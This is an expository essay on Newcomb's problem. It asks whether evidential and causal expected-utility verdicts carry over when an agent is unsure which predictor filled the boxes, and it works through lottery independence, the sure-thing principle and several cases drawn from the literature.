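# Whether Expected-Utility Preferences Carry Over When an Agent Is Unsure Which Predictor Acted in a Newcomb Problem

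## Lotteries, predictors and what it means to carry a preference over

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should guide choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent, meaning whoever has to choose, faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent's choice cannot change the contents.

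| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever column the agent is in. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it is the argument for taking both. The argument for taking one is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

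The agent in a Newcomb problem is usually assumed to understand everything about the arrangement except what was predicted, as in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). A real agent would rarely know this much. It might not know who had filled the boxes, how accurate that predictor was, or whether the predictor had used a brain scan, a questionnaire or a coin. These details matter because something has to explain the predictor's accuracy. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe one case fully, including how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) answers with a detailed account of how a predictor could become accurate and what the person choosing should believe about that accuracy. A *predictor setup* is a full description of this kind, covering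 who predicted, how accurately, what the prediction responded to and how it fixed the payoffs.

Suppose the agent does not know which setup it is in, but knows what it should do in each one or how it ranks ordinary gambles. A *transfer principle* is a claim that these verdicts or preferences already determine the right choice. Philosophers and economists have argued over such claims for decades, mostly under other names: the sure-thing principle, independence, dynamic consistency, and the "why ain'cha rich" argument, which starts from the fact that one-boxers end up wealthier.

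### Two kinds of expected utility

The two main theories of rational choice agree that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is an average of how good the act's possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. They disagree about which probabilities to use. (To keep the arithmetic short, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility.)

Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic source is Richard Jeffrey's work of the 1960s, uses probabilities conditional on the act:

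EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, u measures how good a state is in combination with the act, and P(S | A) is how probable the agent would find S on learning that it was going to do A. Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

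So under EDT the agent takes one box, by a wide margin. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*a* on average and taking both is worth 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000, so taking one box is worth more whenever *a* is above 50.05%.

Critics of EDT object that it runs together evidence and influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias: a head on this toss is evidence of a head on the next, but does nothing to bring it about. On the critics' view an agent should care about what its act would bring about, and should be unmoved by what the act is merely a sign of. Causal decision theory (CDT) builds this in. In David Lewis's version,

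EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do, and do not, depend causally on what it does. Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On one, the opaque box is full, so that one box would yield $1,000,000 and both would yield $1,001,000. On the other it is empty, and the yields would be $0 and $1,000. The act has no influence on which hypothesis is true, so the same probabilities go into both calculations. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, then:

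- one box: $1,000,000*p*
- both boxes: $1,000,000*p* + $1,000

With the 90% predictor, *p* depends on what the agent expects of itself. It is 0.9 for an agent certain it will one-box, 0.1 for an agent certain it will two-box, and 0.5 for an agent who thinks both equally likely. At 0.5, the expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of *p*, so under CDT the agent takes both boxes however good the predictor is. Robert Stalnaker's and Brian Skyrms's causal formulas differ but give the same answer here.

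Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the appeal of the causal answer with a trusted friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you already know the advice. Schwarz also gives the two-boxer's reply to the point that one-boxers end up richer, which is that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers too, but flying business class did not make them rich. One-boxers can answer that they were told to get as much money as possible, and did. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than fifty years.

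### Lotteries and independence

Much of decision theory started from lotteries, which are simpler than Newcomb problems. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes, each with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does after choosing the lottery. For example, a ticket with a 90% chance of a million dollars is a lottery.

We can use lotteries to measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery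 gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, Bangkok scores 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This procedure presumes that people value lotteries by expected utility in the first place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what it takes to justify that. Suppose the agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
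- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it likes A at least as well as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C. (The mixture has to give A and B some chance of coming up.)

Then we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four conditions. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

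Independence is the condition that matters most here. Let A be a 90% chance of $1,000,000, and let B be a 10% chance of $1,001,000 with $1,000 otherwise. Almost anyone would prefer A. Now suppose you name A or B before a fair coin is tossed. On heads you get the one you named, and on tails you get a third prize, C, whichever you named. Independence implies that you should still name A, whatever C is worth.

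Independence is hard to dispute in the abstract, but people do violate it in practice. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Those tickets pay the same in both options before and after the change, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that independence is too strict a requirement.

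Either way, the theorem covers only choices between options whose probabilities are given, which economists call choice under risk. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to form her own probabilities. She may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to this mountain on this day. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes is more like the mountaineer than like someone holding a lottery ticket, and the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes may also shift with what it decides to do.

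### The sure-thing principle

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) set out to extend expected utility to cases where the agent isn't given any probabilities. He illustrated his central idea with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election is relevant to whether it is a good buy. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he buys without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic would be accepted so readily.

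The *sure-thing principle* states the idea more exactly. If two acts are equally good when an event E is false, the agent should rank them as she would on the supposition that E is true. The principle needs a proviso for acts that are themselves evidence for or against E. It is the counterpart of independence for events whose probabilities are not given. Under both principles, the agent should ignore whatever two options have in common when comparing them.

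Applying this to the businessman requires a hybrid act that nobody in the story considers. Let E be a Republican win, and let the hybrid be to buy if E is true and not buy otherwise. The hybrid and not buying have the same result if E is false, so their ranking depends on the case where E is true. Buying is better in that case, so the hybrid beats not buying. Buying and the hybrid have the same result if E is true, so their ranking depends on the case where E is false. Buying is better there too, so it beats the hybrid and, by transitivity, beats not buying. The businessman cannot perform the hybrid act, since he must decide before the election, but Savage's theory requires him to have preferences about it.

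Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, proves that the converse fails, so one can accept the businessman's reasoning by cases without accepting P2. Under P2, the postulate Savage wrote into his system, if two acts give the same outcome whenever E is false, replacing that shared outcome with another does not change their ranking. Liu's counterexample amounts to an agent who wants the same prize whether or not E happens and doesn't care which prize it is. If the prize when E is false is *a*, the agent prefers *a* when E is true, and if it is *b*, the agent prefers *b*. This violates P2 but not the businessman's reasoning, because the agent has no steady preference given E from which that reasoning could begin.

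### A forecaster or a coin

In one example, an agent faces Newcomb's two boxes with the standard payoffs. With probability *q*, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time filled the opaque box in the usual way. Otherwise, someone tossed a fair coin and put the million in the box if it landed heads. The agent knows all of this except which of the two happened, and its choice is no evidence about which one did.

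If the agent knew that the forecaster had acted, the sums would be the ones above: under EDT it would take one box, $900,000 against $101,000. If it knew that the coin had decided, its choice would carry no news about the contents, and under EDT it would take both, $501,000 against $500,000. When it knows neither, the probability that the opaque box is full is

- given one-boxing: 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*
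- given two-boxing: 0.1*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 − 0.4*q*

Taking one box is then worth $500,000 + $400,000*q*, and taking both is worth $501,000 − $400,000*q*. Taking one box is worth more when 800,000*q* exceeds 1,000, that is, when *q* exceeds 1/800.

| Probability *q* of the forecaster | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1/800 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
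| 1/10 | $540,000 | $461,000 |
| 1/2 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The threshold is so low that an agent following EDT can be more than 99.8% sure that a coin filled the box and still leave the $1,000. Because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box, raising the probability of getting it by one part in a thousand is enough to offset the loss. The threshold also agrees with the earlier one, since at *q* = 1/800 the mixture of forecaster and coin is right 50.05% of the time.

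Under CDT, none of this affects which act is better. Let *m* be the agent's probability that the forecaster predicted one-boxing, given that the forecaster acted. The probability of a full box is then *qm* + 0.5(1 − *q*). CDT uses this probability for both acts, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of *q*.

### Three versions of the transfer principle

There are three different things an agent might hope to carry over to the case where it does not know the setup.

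1. **From known setups to the unknown setup.** Suppose that, for every setup the agent thinks possible, act A would be at least as good as act B if the agent knew that setup to be the actual one, and that for at least one of them A would be better. Then A is the better choice when the agent does not know which setup is actual.

2. **From lotteries to acts.** Suppose the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M. Suppose also that, conditional on its doing A, each outcome has the probability that L gives it, and that, conditional on its doing B, each outcome has the probability that M gives it. Then the agent should prefer A to B.

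3. **From plan to act.** Suppose the agent, before the time for action, rationally chooses a *policy*, a rule that fixes what it will do in every situation it might meet. Then, when one of those situations arises, it should do what the policy prescribes.

Version 1 is the businessman's reasoning, with setups in place of election results. Under EDT it doesn't apply to the forecaster and the coin, because an EDT agent who knew which setup she faced would take one box in one and two boxes in the other. It does apply if the coin is replaced with a second predictor who is right exactly 50.05% of the time, since an EDT agent who knew she faced this predictor would be indifferent between the two acts. Version 1 then implies that an agent who is unsure which predictor acted should take one box, as she would if she knew it was the forecaster, however small the chance that it was.

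For example, if *q* is 1/2, one-boxing goes with a 70% chance of $1,000,000 and a 30% chance of nothing, while two-boxing goes with a 30% chance of $1,001,000 and a 70% chance of $1,000. If two ordinary lottery tickets offered these prizes at these odds, with no predictor involved, most people would readily take the first. According to version 2, anyone who takes the first ticket should also take one box.

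Version 3 adds time to the problem. Suppose the agent hears about the arrangement before anyone has filled the boxes, and learns that just before choosing it will be told whether the forecaster or the coin was responsible. It has four policies to pick from, since it can plan on one box or two for each piece of news. If the forecaster's prediction tracks the policy with 90% accuracy, then at *q* = 1/2 the best policy is "one box if it was the forecaster, both if it was the coin", worth $700,500 on average. If the agent is later told it was the forecaster, then under version 3 it should take one box, as planned. An agent has *dynamic consistency* if it carries out, when the time comes, the plan it rationally chose earlier. In Savage's theory, a person decides once, now, for all contingencies, so a choice to be made after an observation is really a choice among plans made before it. Later writers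 again treated the plan and the act as separate choices, and a theorem of the economist Peter Hammond connects keeping to plans with independence.

An agent can satisfy one of the three versions and violate another. A CDT agent satisfies version 1, because it takes both boxes whether it knows the forecaster acted, knows the coin did, or knows neither. It violates version 2, because it would choose the 70% ticket over its rival but still take both boxes at *q* = 1/2. It also violates version 3. If it could choose a policy before the forecaster looked, it would choose the $700,500 one, because its policy would then help cause the prediction, but on hearing "forecaster" it would take both boxes. An EDT agent satisfies version 2 automatically, because its formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes conditional on each act. Someone with Allais's preferences could also satisfy version 2, by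 carrying an unorthodox ranking of lotteries over to acts unchanged. Obeying all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences over lotteries therefore doesn't commit an agent to any particular choice of boxes.

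## When the best act is known for each possible predictor but not which one acted

According to version 1 of the transfer principle, an act that is best in every setup the agent thinks possible is still best when she doesn't know which setup she is in. Whether that is true depends on whether her choice is evidence about the setup (for an EDT agent) or could affect it (for a CDT agent).

### When verdicts carry over

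Call the possible setups T₁, T₂ and so on, with exactly one of them actual. For any state of the world S, the rules of probability give

P(S | A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | A) × P(S | A and Tᵢ)

If we put this into EDT's formula and collect the terms for each setup, we get

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | A) × EU(A | Tᵢ)

where EU(A | Tᵢ) is the value A would have for the agent once she had learned that Tᵢ was actual. So the value of an act in an unknown setup is an average of its values in the known ones, weighted by how probable each setup is given that act.

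Now suppose her choice is no evidence about the setup, so that P(Tᵢ | A) and P(Tᵢ | B) both equal P(Tᵢ). Then A and B have the same weights, and

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × [EU(A | Tᵢ) − EU(B | Tᵢ)]

If A is at least as good as B in every setup, no term in this sum is negative. If A is also better in some setup that has a positive probability, the sum is positive and A wins. For an EDT agent whose choice is no evidence about the setup, version 1 is therefore a theorem. (This assumes that how an act turns out in one setup doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in another, which isn't true of every predictor.)

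If the weights differ, the subtraction no longer works, and A can be worse overall despite being better in every setup. Similarly, one hospital can have better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse overall rate, because a larger share of its cases are severe.

Under CDT, if the agent cannot influence which setup is actual, the weights are P(Tᵢ) for every act. The subtraction then works even if her choice is evidence about the setup. If she could influence the setup, she would have to weight each setup by how likely it would be to come about if she did a given act, and those weights could again differ between acts.

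The philosopher Boris Kment observes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that EDT and CDT both support a dominance principle of the same form, but with different independence conditions. Evidentialists require each state to have the same probability given either act, while causalists require the agent to be certain that her act makes no difference to which state holds. The causal condition is familiar from arguments for two-boxing, and *Timeless Decision Theory* includes it when stating the dominance principle behind them.

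Both sides need some condition, as an example from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* shows. An extortionist will smash a driver's windshield, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays $10. Whether the windshield ends up whole or broken, she does better to keep the $10. But she should obviously pay, because paying keeps the windshield whole.

### A box that is always full or always empty

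Only one of the two conditions holds when the choice is evidence about the setup but can't affect it. Suppose one predictor puts the million in the opaque box for everybody, and another leaves it empty for everybody. The agent doesn't know which one prepared her boxes. If she takes only the opaque box, she should be 90% sure that the predictor who always fills it prepared them, but if she takes both, she should be only 10% sure of that.

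| | Predictor who always fills the box | Predictor who never fills it | EDT value when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

An EDT agent who knew which predictor had acted would take both boxes in either case and be $1,000 better off. When she doesn't know, she takes one box, so Version 1 fails for her. It holds for a CDT agent, who takes both boxes in all three situations.

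The table is Newcomb's problem with the columns relabeled, so that "predictor who always fills the box" replaces "million in the opaque box". Every payoff and probability is the same as with the forecaster who is right 90% of the time. If the contents of the box count as part of the setup, version 1 without an independence condition implies two-boxing in the ordinary problem, so a one-boxer has no reason to accept it. Excluding the contents from the setup wouldn't help, because a predictor who always fills the box is a legitimate setup and leads to the same numbers.

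It may seem odd to call someone a predictor who treats everyone alike, but *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a realistic case. The predictor there finds out whether most people in some population would take one box, and fills the box for all of them if so and for none of them if not. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 90% or 10%, say, but not which. Someone who starts out thinking these equally likely, and who sees herself as typical, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, the probability that the share is 90% becomes

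(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and if she takes both it becomes 0.1. These are the figures in the table. The predictor is right about everyone who makes one of the choices and wrong about everyone who makes the other, but from where she stands it is 90% reliable.

The paper concludes that she should take both boxes, because she has no influence on what most people do. Its argument starts from the *smoking lesion*, a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Susan enjoys smoking and would rather smoke whether or not she has the lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, although smoking is a sign of the lesion. Evidentialists usually agree, and explain why with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by giving people a craving, Susan can notice whether she has the craving, and her decision to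 smoke then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. This restores the evidential condition, so the verdict that she should smoke carries over from the two cases where she knows whether she has the lesion to the case where she doesn't.

*When to take one box, when to take two* then changes the story so that everyone has the same desires and the lesion works by making people more likely to follow a decision rule that recommends smoking, so there is no craving to notice in advance. The paper still favours smoking, and it asks how an evidentialist who smokes in the original case could defend abstaining in the new one. An evidentialist can answer that Susan's choice is evidence about the lesion in the new case but wasn't in the original. The two sides already disagreed about whether that difference should matter.

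The same paper gives another example of a verdict that fails to carry over, this time with a more ordinary predictor. The predictor sorts people into categories by something they can't easily check about themselves, such as brain volume, and knows how often people in each category take one box. In one case, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

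Suppose a participant knows these figures. If she also knew her category, her choice would tell her nothing about the box, and under EDT she would take both:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows she is in the larger category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Knows she is in the smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Doesn't know her category | $770,000 | $231,000 |

If she doesn't know her category, taking one box raises the probability that she is in the smaller category from 20% to 73%, and taking both lowers it to 11%. This is enough to make an EDT agent switch from taking both boxes to taking one, even though the predictor behaves the same way.

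Real people sometimes behave like this. In experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, some participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, but would have refused if they had known, whatever the other player had done. Shafir and Tversky suggested that the same thing might explain some one-boxing. They also gave 40 people a Newcomb problem for stakes of around a dollar, with a made-up story about a successful prediction program, and 65% took one box. An EDT agent who had thought through both cases would show the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish evidential reasoning from a failure to think the cases through. Because so little money was at stake, it is also weak evidence of what people would do after careful thought.

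### Predictors of uncertain accuracy

Often the agent will be unsure how good the predictor is. If she is unsure how it works, but every method she thinks possible would make it right 70% of the time about either choice, she can treat it as a 70% predictor and ignore the methods. *When to take one box, when to take two* gives a short proof of this from the definition of conditional probability.

An EDT agent who is unsure how accurate the predictor is can use the average of the possible accuracies, weighted by probability, if her choice is no evidence about which is correct. Suppose she thinks the predictor is equally likely to be right 99% of the time or 40% of the time. The average is 69.5%, so taking one box is worth $695,000 and taking both is worth $306,000. She takes one box, though she would take both if she knew she faced the less accurate predictor. She would switch to taking both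 if her probability for the more accurate predictor fell below about 17%. The spread of the possible accuracies makes no difference, because under EDT the value of each act is linear in the predictor's accuracy.

The average stops being the right figure when the choice is itself evidence about the predictor. Imagine a generous predictor who fills the box for 95% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and a stingy one who fills it for 10% of one-boxers and 5% of two-boxers. An EDT agent who knew which she faced would take one box either way, by $950,000 to $901,000 with the generous predictor and by $100,000 to $51,000 with the stingy one. But suppose that two-boxers nearly always meet the generous predictor, so that taking both boxes makes it 90% likely and taking one makes it 10% likely. Then:

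- one box: 0.1 × $950,000 + 0.9 × $100,000 = $185,000
- both boxes: 0.9 × $901,000 + 0.1 × $51,000 = $816,000

Here EDT switches from recommending one box to recommending both, so neither one-boxers nor two-boxers can rely on an unrestricted version 1.

Private knowledge can have a milder effect of this kind. A predictor may be right about 70% of people while a particular participant has reason to think that it does worse with people like her. *When to take one box, when to take two* simulates a participant who knows that she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population and has firm expectations about how people in each category choose. She should think the predictor 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box but only 28.7% likely to be right if she takes both. Under EDT she would still take one box, but her expected advantage from doing so would shrink from $399,000 to $55,000.

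Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, instead consider the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. They think one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the prediction. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each prediction given the choice, and the agent controls P(*y*), the probability of each choice. Against an accurate predictor, she does best by making one-boxing certain. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls P(*g*) and the agent controls P(*y* | *g*), which must be the same for both values of *g* because she can't see the prediction. She then does best by taking both boxes, whatever P(*g*) is.

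The agent can't be playing both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice she makes, and she takes one box with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was. Her choice is then statistically independent of the prediction, so the box is full just as often when she takes both boxes as when she takes one, and the predictor can't be right 90% of the time about both choices. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless she is certain to make one choice. This is why Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. Above 50%, it doesn't affect whether the games conflict, but it still determines what an EDT agent does, since she switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at 50.05%.

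If Wolpert and Benford are right, an agent who doesn't know her predictor may also not know which game she is in. Version 1 couldn't help her then, because the two games have opposite answers. But *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that the two-boxer's game leaves out the predictor's skill, without which there is no Newcomb problem. The objection seems sound. A two-boxer can agree that the prediction and the choice match 90% of the time. She denies only that the choice affects the prediction, so she leaves the correlation out of her calculation.

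### A predictor who may not have moved yet

Wolpert and Benford also say that their solution would be the same if the predictor moved after the agent. To a causalist, the order is crucial. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes an agent who doesn't know the order. The Predictor may have already filled the opaque box or left it empty, based on a forecast, as in the usual problem. Or it may be waiting to see what she takes, and will put the million in the box only if she takes that box alone. The Predictor moves first about half the time. A Metapredictor with an excellent record of predicting both the Predictor and the agent tells her that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the Predictor has already moved.

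An EDT agent takes one box. If she does, the Predictor has probably moved already and probably foresaw her choice, so the million is probably there. If she takes both, the Predictor is probably still watching and she will get $1,000. She would also take one box if she knew the order, whichever it was. The theorem above doesn't cover this case, because her choice is strong evidence about the setup, but her preference for one box still carries over.

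A CDT agent has more trouble. She would take one box if she knew that the Predictor was waiting, because her choice would then cause the million to appear, and she would take both if she knew that it had already moved. Her verdicts differ, so version 1 is no help, and she has to weigh the two possibilities. Let *r* be her probability that the Predictor is still waiting, and let *m* be the probability that the box is full if it isn't. Then:

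- one box: $1,000,000 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*]
- both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − *r*)*m* + $1,000

Taking one box is better by $1,000,000*r* − $1,000, which is positive when *r* is above 1/1000. This difference does not depend on the Predictor's accuracy, but *r* depends on what she expects to do. Suppose she fully trusts the Metapredictor. If she expects to take both boxes, *r* is close to 1 and she should take one, but if she expects to take one, *r* is close to 0 and she should take both. Bostrom points out that each decision therefore undermines itself. The two acts tie only when she thinks the probability that she will take both is exactly 1/1000.

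The trap needs an extremely good Metapredictor. If the Metapredictor errs on 1% of one-boxers, then even an agent who is certain to take one box should assign a 1% probability to the Predictor still waiting. That is ten times the threshold of 0.1%, so she can take one box and be content with her choice. If the Metapredictor errs on fewer than 0.1% of one-boxers, CDT's advice changes as she makes up her mind. A theorem by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows that a theory can avoid such changes only by violating the sure-thing principle.

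### Is causal independence enough?

So far CDT agents have been able to rely on version 1 whenever their choice doesn't affect the setup. Spencer and Wells think this is a mistake, although they are two-boxers. Their main counterexample has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box of the same colour. The agent presses one button, with either hand, and gets what is in that box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% about left-handed ones.

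| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with her right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with her left, wherever the money is, and nothing she does now can move the money, so by causal dominance she should never use her left hand. But people who use their right hand find the $100 only 10% of the time and average $15, while people who use their left hand find it half the time and average $50. Spencer and Wells say she ought to use her left hand, on whichever button she likes.

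An orthodox causalist can reply that, as in Newcomb's problem, people who choose the dominated option end up richer, and two-boxers already reject that as an argument against dominance. A left-handed presser would always have had $5 more if she had pressed the same button with her right hand. Spencer and Wells answer that one-boxers are richer because they nearly always choose in a room with more than a million dollars in it, while two-boxers nearly always choose in a room with $1,000. The button-pressers all choose in rooms with $105, so a poorer room can't explain why right-handers end up with less. This is a good answer to the comparison with Newcomb's problem, but the left-hander would still have had $5 more by using her other hand. A causalist can keep dominance if she is willing to accept $15 on average where others get $50.

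Spencer and Wells attribute the failure to the ranking's inability to guide the agent. Suppose she decides to press the white button with her right hand because she thinks this has the highest causal expected value. Once she has decided, she should expect the money to be in the black box, so she no longer has that reason. The same happens with the black button. In their view, a ranking can guide her only if she can know which option ranks highest and would still know it if she supposed that she would choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that two-boxing gets her more than one-boxing would, even on the supposition that she will take both boxes. They therefore replace the usual dominance argument with the principle that if an agent can know in this stable way which option would in fact have the best result, she should choose it.

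This saves most of what a causalist wanted from version 1. Spencer and Wells accept that if one option causally dominates *all* the others, an agent who can work out the consequences of her beliefs should choose it. In the button case, no option dominates all the others, since pressing white with the right hand does worse than either way of pressing black if the money is in the black box. When the only options are one box and both boxes, beating the rival is the same as beating every other option. So their counterexample doesn't threaten two-boxing by an agent who is merely unsure which predictor filled the box. (It may threaten it for an agent who can't work out the consequences in time. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who has calculated which of three doors is best and then lost her notes. She should take the door she remembers as nearly the best, even if another door dominates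 it.)

A one-boxer has to deny that the best option is the one that would have the best result given what is in the boxes. In correspondence with Spencer and Wells, Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested that the best option is instead the one EDT would favour if the agent learned every fact that her choice is no evidence about. This proposal uses the evidential independence condition to define what is objectively best. Spencer and Wells object with a case in which an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. If a predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Suppose the $100 is in box A. It seems obvious that taking box A would be best, even if she couldn't have known it, but on Ahmed's proposal the envelope is best.

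### When the past has already settled the choice

Kment, too, thinks that causal dominance is false as it stands, for a reason that bears more directly on Newcomb's problem. The problem arises in Ahmed's bet about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that she will keep it down.

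| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in both columns, and she has no influence on the past or the laws. But if she raises it, P must have been false, and she loses $1, so raising it is like betting that she won't take the bet she is taking. If she keeps it down, P must have been true, and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment think she should keep it down.

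Kment's diagnosis is that an agent should hold fixed whatever her choice doesn't causally affect, and should judge each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. Write ◇A for the claim that they leave A possible. On Kment's restricted principle, A is better than B if there is a way of dividing up the possibilities such that:

- the agent is certain that which possibility holds doesn't depend on whether she does A or B
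- each possibility *h* has the same probability given ◇A, given ◇B, and given neither: P(*h* | ◇A) = P(*h* | ◇B) = P(*h*)
- A is at least as good as B in every possibility, and better in at least one that has some probability.

The arm bet fails the second requirement, which is the new one. P is certainly false if the facts leave it possible for her to raise her arm, and certainly true if they leave it possible for her to keep it down.

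In Newcomb's problem, the answer then depends on whether the agent thinks the past has already settled what she will do. Suppose she thinks that the predictor is 99% reliable and that the box is as likely to be full as empty.

| The agent is certain that | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| the past and the laws leave both choices open | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| the past and the laws settle her choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

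If an agent is certain that both choices are open, the restricted principle applies and she should take both boxes, as under CDT. If she is certain that the past settles her choice, the principle doesn't apply and she should take one box, as under EDT. If she is certain of neither, she uses a weighted average of the EDT and CDT values. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, whether or not the past settles her choice, and trusts the predictor equally in either case. Kment's formula then favours one box if she thinks the chance that the past settles her choice is more than about 1 in 490. So the restricted principle supports two-boxing only for people who are almost sure that their choices are open.

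Kment considers the objection that the jump between the rows of the table is implausibly abrupt. If an agent is certain that the past makes one of her choices 99.99% likely without settling it, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that the past settles it, the value of taking one box rises by $490,000. Kment replies that the values depend on how probable a full box is given that an act is possible, and that this probability also jumps. When both choices are open, it is 50% for each. When the choice is settled, one-boxing is possible only if she is going to one-box, so the probability of a full box given that one-boxing is possible is 99%. This explains where the jump comes from, but it probably won't persuade someone who finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

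Causalists also have replies to the arm bet. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against cases of this kind by treating the laws of nature as predictors. James Joyce, who also defends CDT, has argued that if the past has settled an agent's act, she isn't really making a choice, so when she deliberates she should consider only the possibility that the past hasn't settled it. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. Suppose someone is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she will bet against it to win the dollar, which can't be right.

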